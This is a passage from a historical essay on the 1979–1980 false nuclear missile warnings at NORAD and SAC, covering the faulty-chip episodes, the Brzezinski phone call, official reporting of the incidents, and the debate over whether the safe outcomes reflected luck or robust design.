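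A hardware fault caused the next false warnings. On 28 May 1980, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time screens at the alternate NMCC showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone acted, and NORAD began to investigate. Brown reported this episode and two more serious ones to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

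The NORAD paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) gives the fullest chronology of 3 June. The times below come from that paper and from the intervals in Brown's memo. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the incident a minute later, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

| Time (approximate) | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs, and 18 seconds later a larger number, soon 200 |
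| 2:27 | SAC sounds its klaxon; bomber and tanker crews run to their aircraft and start engines |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The NMCC's display shows 200 SLBMs |
| 2:39 | The NMCC convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterward a display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already |
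| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The NMCC convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The NMCC ends the conference |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had good reasons to doubt the numbers almost from the start. The sensors showed nothing, the counts followed no sequence a real attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks. When SAC called NORAD about the first missiles, NORAD had no sign of them. The klaxon sounded anyway because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. SAC regarded this as a precaution, since crews could shut the engines down again after a false alarm, but bombers caught on the ground would be lost.

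The decision at 2:49 is harder to explain. NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier, and Hart and Goldwater report that every command post agreed. They write that the NMCC's duty officer called the higher conference, a Threat Assessment Conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference also set protective measures in motion. Pacific Command's aircraft took off as a result and stayed up for several hours. At Andrews, the president's command post had taxied into position for takeoff before an officer told it to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because the prepared responses followed so directly from the call that the duty officer could not use it only to tell everyone there was no threat.

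Bartholomew (1980), *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memo from the following week, gives the length of each June alarm as about three minutes. SAC's first false display on 3 June may have lasted about that long, but false data kept appearing, and Brown counted 32 minutes from the first display to the end of the conference.

Investigators traced all three episodes to a small computer that formatted NORAD's results as messages and sent them to the other posts. It transmitted constantly to show that the lines were working, using messages in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its staff had no way to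 see the messages going out to the other posts.

The broken chip was dangerous only because of the message design. If the line check had used a plain test pattern, the same fault would have garbled that pattern. Engineers had added the constant messages to make the system more dependable, but this also allowed a fault in a cheap chip to produce a false attack warning. Perrow's doubts about added safeguards apply here, although the independent sensors, also a form of redundancy, gave officers their best evidence that the warning was false.

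To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, with new software meant to detect the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the software failed to detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the NMCC's showed 6 missiles and the alternate NMCC's showed 2,020. SAC's crews again started their engines. The NMCC ended its Missile Display Conference within a few minutes this time, but SAC did not stand down until 17 minutes after the first display. The GAO lists 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that officers did not escalate the incident to that level.

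The evidence that the chip caused the fault is strong but incomplete. Budura notes that the computers were in the same configuration in all three episodes, and specialists at Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests," and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point. Four laboratory studies ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. An explanation in which zeros turn into 2s also does not easily account for the counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 on 6 June. The repeat on 6 June is stronger evidence of a fault in one set of equipment than in one component. However, an intermittent fault can easily disappear on a test bench, and NORAD did not need to establish whether the chip was responsible before it switched to a backup with different hardware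 and software.

NORAD then changed the line check to an ordinary status message, added codes that would expose a corrupted warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These changes dealt with the particular fault. Nobody can say how common such faults had been, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data that came from its own equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three cases a year. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony to Congress, reported that false events had not stopped.

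### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. phone call

The best-known story about these warnings is also the hardest to assign to a particular date. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told it in his 1996 memoir, in a passage the National Security Archive reproduces. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour.

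If Sagan's time of 8:50 a.m. for the NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979 is right, the call that woke Brzezinski in the middle of the night could not have been about that alarm. Writers placed the call on that date because Gates blamed exercise tapes. The Archive did so in 2012, and UPI (2019) even moved the alarm itself to 3 a.m. The call does not fit October 1979 either. That warning concerned a single missile, and Odom told Brzezinski afterward that he "could have put" Brzezinski and the president on the line, which implies that he had not.

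The night of 3 June 1980 fits much better. The Threat Assessment Conference took place just before 3 a.m. in Washington, and a 2020 Archive headline quoted what Odom wrote about it, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." The numbers are close too. Brzezinski later told *Politico*, in an interview quoted by WTXL, that the caller had reported 200 missiles, and the false displays that night included 200, 220 and 2,020. After the Archive's 2020 release, Kimball redated the call to June but kept the test software as its cause, which cannot be right because test software played no part on 3 June.

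Even with the date corrected, parts of the story are doubtful. NORAD had judged the data false before the Threat Assessment Conference began, and the conference call lasted only eight minutes. Odom would have had to miss or distrust that judgment and telephone Brzezinski three times before the conference ended. If he addressed his note about the "eerie" call to Brzezinski, as he did most of his reports on these incidents, it is a strange thing to write to a man he had woken with news of a nuclear attack. Neither Brown's memo of 7 June nor the fact sheet that Brzezinski sent to Brown mentions a call to Brzezinski.

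Most likely, Odom did call Brzezinski on 3 June, and someone who later told the story confused the cause of that false warning with the cause of the November one. Accounts of how close Brzezinski came to waking the president rely on his own recollection and Gates's retelling of it.

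## How the incidents were reported, and what they show about hidden risk

The confusion over Brzezinski's phone call may be innocent, since people described the call from memory years later. Other false accounts of these incidents are harder to excuse. An official who gives one may be lying, repeating an honest mistake, mentioning only the reassuring facts, or leaving out whatever is secret. The difference matters for safety because colleagues can correct an honest mistake once better evidence turns up, but a person who lies about an incident usually wants to keep the evidence from them.

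### Missing and altered evidence from 1962

The clearest deception Sagan found was at Malmstrom. In his debate with Waltz, he writes that someone altered the evidence in a later investigation so that higher authorities would not learn how officers had rigged the launch system. Nobody needed to conceal that the wing could launch, because General Power had ordered it to find a way. But the method was embarrassing because it bypassed the second vote, the missile's main protection against unauthorized launch. Officers at SAC headquarters who saw only the altered evidence had no reason to ask how a few airmen had done this, or whether others could do it again.

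Other evidence from 1962 is missing for more ordinary reasons. Nobody investigated the Vandenberg launch, so there was no report on it. The false missile warnings of that October remained "virtually unknown for many years," according to the National Security Archive.

Incomplete counts also reached the White House. In March 1978, after Carter visited the NMCC, Brzezinski (1978) told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since the BMEWS radars began operating in 1960, or about one every two and a half years. That may be accurate under a narrow definition, such as alarms from BMEWS alone. But in a later period of only eighteen months, officers held 147 calls to evaluate possible threats, and Carter needed to know the definition to interpret the figure he was given.

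### The wrong tape and the cable to NATO

Newspapers reported the false warning of 9 November 1979 within two days. Pentagon briefers told reporters that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. UPI was still repeating this explanation in 2019, adding that a lieutenant colonel had used the wrong machine and fed a war-games tape into the warning system. Inside the government, however, Brown blamed nobody, and General Hartinger never determined whether a person was at fault.

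The briefers may have believed the tape story, which was roughly right about where the false attack came from. But it put the blame on one careless operator and left out that NORAD was running tests on a live system after its superiors had refused to pay for a separate one. Hartinger's letter could have corrected the story, but it was secret.

On 28 November the State Department sent its mission to NATO a cable for briefing the allies. Diplomats feared that Moscow would use the incident to "cast doubt on the reliability of our nuclear control" while the allies were debating whether to accept new American nuclear weapons in Europe. The cable's account of the cause was reasonably accurate, but it attributed the fighter launches to an earlier alert that Sagan found had never happened. The diplomats may have received bad information, since Brown's memo to Carter was top secret. But the mistake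 suited their purpose, because it made the false warning seem to have set fewer forces in motion than it had.

The press may also have received a false account of who knew about the warning. Sources told the *New York Times* that it was too minor to justify notifying top government or military officials. In 2012 the National Security Archive called this misleading because it believed that Odom had telephoned Brzezinski during the incident. If the call came in June 1980, that objection fails. Brown's memo also supports the sources about civilian leaders, since officers never convened the Missile Attack Conference, which would have included the president. When Senator Hart asked at NORAD why nobody had informed Carter or Brown at the time, the briefers apparently did not dispute his premise. They replied that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

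The sources' claims about military officials are harder to accept, because a Threat Assessment Conference was meant to bring in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The sources may have misled the press about these officials, though probably not about the president.

### Assurances and the failures that followed

In the memo that Odom forwarded in November 1979, Brown told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated." His remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. The rule left the hazard in place and depended on people following a procedure. On 6 March 1980 they gave the warning, but test data still went out as real, although the warning made the leak harmless. On 5 March, test data had leaked from a new radar's own computer, by a route that the rule did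 not cover.

William Perry reported both leaks to Brown on 7 March, in a memo filed with those of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the good news was that the test procedures precluded any false alert. The transcribed memo continues, "However I am convinced that we have done everything that can be done." The word "not" is probably missing, because he then sends an assistant secretary to NORAD at once to recommend further corrections. The Joint Chiefs' staff had also drafted a memo, which a reviewer advised the chairman to shelve because it added nothing to Perry's. But the staff had blamed a different operator for the second leak. Somebody needed to resolve that discrepancy before correcting the procedure.

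A week later, on 14 March, Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition" of the November incident. His assurance held through the incidents of 1980 if it meant only that a simulated attack would not send aircraft into the air again. But it gave his superiors no reason to expect trouble from another part of the same computer system, and that trouble came within three months.

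The fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, which the National Security Archive has published, followed the same pattern. It acknowledged that the cause of the false warning two days earlier was still unknown. It nevertheless assured him that staff at every command center had "performed well" and that "extensive corrective actions" would prevent another incident like November's, but the fault returned the next afternoon.

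Brown's tone changed after that. In a headline on its 2020 posting, the National Security Archive quotes him telling Carter that he considered the situation "very serious." In July he warned that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause another false alert, a more honest forecast than the one he had given in November. But in a 13 June memo on how to answer reporters, he had stopped promising that the computers would work and instead promised that people would always catch their errors. In a passage quoted by Time magazine, he conceded that the automated parts of the system "may generate ambiguous or misleading indications," but insisted there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action.

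Journalists had raised the danger that Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond with an alert of their own, but Brown did not address it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this could escalate, with each side's precautions seeming to confirm the other side's false alarm. An unnamed defense official would not rule this out, and hoped that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do."

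The military did learn some things between November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD launched no fighters in June. Afterward, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Bruce Blair, whose work the National Security Archive cites, found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures.

### The Soviet protest

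On 14 November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message about the false warning. He called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that "there should be no errors in such matters." A footnote to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* quotes Brezhnev's complaint that nobody had reported the incident to Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown or "any responsible officials." He was probably right about Carter and Brown but wrong about responsible officials, since senior officers had judged the warning false in a conference call.

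Odom thought the message was "not a serious communication but an opening shot in a propaganda campaign." He had some grounds for this, because the Soviet news agency TASS was making the same points in public by the next day. But the message also raised a real problem, one that Odom had privately raised himself. Six weeks earlier, after his 4 a.m. call about the supposed missile off Oregon, he had described it as "a very chilling experience." That fall he also opposed a new option to launch missiles while an attack was under way, arguing that warning systems were "just not good enough," according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019).

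Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly fault Moscow for worrying. He wrote in a memo to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him. Someone crossed out the text, and it is unclear whether Vance received the memo.

Shulman also saw no reason to strain relations with another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's report of that view. The sharp reply went out anyway because Vance had approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a mid-level official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they had written out of "profound and natural concern."

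Odom and the Pentagon did not want a public argument about warning systems to interfere with the deployment of new missiles in Europe. As a result, the government treated a warning about safety mainly as a public relations problem, though none of this amounts to lying.

### Odom and the outside inquiry

After the false warnings of June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to create an investigating commission immediately. The Joint Chiefs and SAC, he wrote, "cannot be left to review the problems alone," and critics would not accept an in-house review by Brown. Sagan later expressed a similar view, that organizations investigate themselves badly. Odom suggested that James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and a critic of the administration, lead the inquiry, partly for the political reason that it would keep Schlesinger out of public debate for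 the summer.

By 17 July Odom was arguing against a proposal by Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, for a White House study of the chances of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, objected that the Pentagon had already done a large study and should handle the matter. He feared that another study would attract "quacks" as well as scientists, and that it could lead to "debates we cannot win" about the vulnerability of the command system.

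Odom's two positions are not direct opposites, because in June he wanted outsiders to investigate a malfunctioning computer system, while Eizenstat wanted the president's own staff to examine a broader and more speculative question. Congress was also investigating by then. Still, Odom expected to lose a debate about vulnerability, which gave him reason to think the critics had a point. He was trying to keep the subject away from the president, whose attention might have forced the Pentagon to answer them.

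### Luck or robustness

Sagan concludes that such reporting hides risk and blocks learning, and that the incidents often ended safely through luck or the judgment of individuals. He argues that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. An overlap with missile tests was a realistic possibility, since Soviet launches prompted a Threat Assessment Conference on 14 March 1980, eight days after the second leak of test data. If the two had overlapped, the sensors would have shown a few real missiles, not the hundreds on NORAD's display. Officers could still have noticed the mismatch, though perhaps not within a minute.

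Brown drew the opposite conclusion. In the memo that Odom forwarded, he wrote that in November 1979 "the systems worked as designed." Separate paths from the sensors to the command posts gave officers the basis for a correct decision, and people could override the computer. He is right that the safe outcome was more than luck, since engineers had built those paths for this purpose. But a few successes, none of them during a crisis, cannot support a claim of "no chance." If each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 had carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 66 percent of the time.

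High reliability theorists also answer that skilled people make dangerous systems safe by departing from the rules when the rules are wrong. For example, Odom wrote that during the warning of 3 October 1979 the duty officer should "technically" have started the higher-level call, which would have included Brown and Brzezinski, but the officer relied on judgment and waited. Yet the airmen at Malmstrom were also skilled people working around a rule. The theory explains why an organization should want such people, but not how to tell in advance which rules they should break.

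Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses can be read as showing either luck or "how robust and well defended the system really is." They criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, put nuclear weapons and early warning among his most accident-prone systems, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He admitted that he might have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. The high reliability theorists relied on air traffic control, which is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled by keeping aircraft far apart and dividing the sky into sectors.

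Leveson and colleagues argue that risk depends on particular design choices, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding a guard against it. The NORAD cases fit this view well. Brown's rule about test connections was a guard, and test data leaked again within four months. The separate test center and the new line-check message removed the hazards.

In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and the incidents had not come very close to nuclear use. He rejects the idea that luck has saved the world. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The political scientist Benoît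 Pelopidas argues that people who leave luck out of this history become overconfident that they can control the next crisis.

Both sides give people much of the credit, but they disagree about whether someone else in the same position would have done as well. A Soviet incident offers a rare test. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centers. All but one recognized the mistake, and the other put its unit on alert. Good judgment was common, which supports Tertrais. But good judgment on average is not enough when a single unit can do great harm. If each of thirty centers had a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one would obey is about 64 percent.

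Sagan's claim about luck is hard to test, because he is right if a false warning leads to war and can call it luck if the warning ends safely. The reports pose a similar problem, since a missing one suggests concealment and a detailed one documents a failure. His claims about organizations, however, can be tested. He expects units to hide incidents or blame operators, and similar faults to return. The new klaxon system at Duluth, the notice of Florida launches in 1962 and the absence of fighter launches in June 1980 are evidence against him, while Malmstrom and the test-data leaks of March 1980 support him. These cases suggest that the military learned quickly when a fix cost little and embarrassed nobody important. It learned more slowly when the fix required money that senior officials had already refused, as with the test center, which they approved only after newspapers had reported a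 false alarm.

How well organizations learn also affects Craig's argument about deterrence. He reasons that leaders who fear nuclear war will avoid starting one, but that their fear cannot prevent accidents, so a future war is more likely to start by accident. If crises keep recurring, he expects one to go wrong eventually. That follows if the risk per crisis stays roughly the same. At a constant 1 percent, the chance of getting through 100 crises is about 37 percent. But if organizations learned enough to halve the risk after each crisis, the chance of getting through any number of crises would never fall below about 98 percent.

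### Human judgment and the time to use it

In a 2023 study for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Pavel Podvig reconstructs the false warnings of June 1980 from declassified documents that Sagan did not have. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything." Officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists told them to respond to it. He finds Hart and Goldwater "way too generous" in accepting that the duty officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference of 3 June only to close the incident. On 6 June SAC sounded its klaxon again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their call.

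This weakens Brown's guarantee without refuting it. SAC's precautions were reversible, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But the incidents show only that people stopped the response early, after some delay. They don't show how a president would have judged a false warning, because none reached a president. Podvig adds that if an AI system had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled whether the warning was real, since the staff there might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

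The Soviet record gives more reason to study procedures than individual heroes. In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of several American missiles to be false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated." Officers higher up would probably have recognized the error as well, and the most serious step they were likely to take was a preliminary command, which would have opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Soviet procedure at the time was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Operators also knew their equipment was unreliable, so they were slow to believe its warnings.

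Soviet officers also made NORAD's mistake of letting test data pass as a real warning. In January 1978 a commander at a radar site in the Far East, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese missile attack went out as a real warning to command posts as high as the General Staff. The army command center canceled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 operators processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Two rival militaries with different equipment made the same kind of error within two years, which is hard to blame on one careless officer. Podvig cannot say whether the Soviet command learned from either case, because secrecy hid any lessons even from other parts of its nuclear forces.

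In Perrow's terms, the Soviet decision to wait for explosions loosened the coupling between a warning and a launch. Odom wanted something similar for the United States. In the June 1980 memo calling for a commission, he also urged Carter to build forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD." Russia's published doctrine has moved the other way since 2020 and now explicitly allows nuclear use when there is reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig suspects the underlying procedures have changed little.
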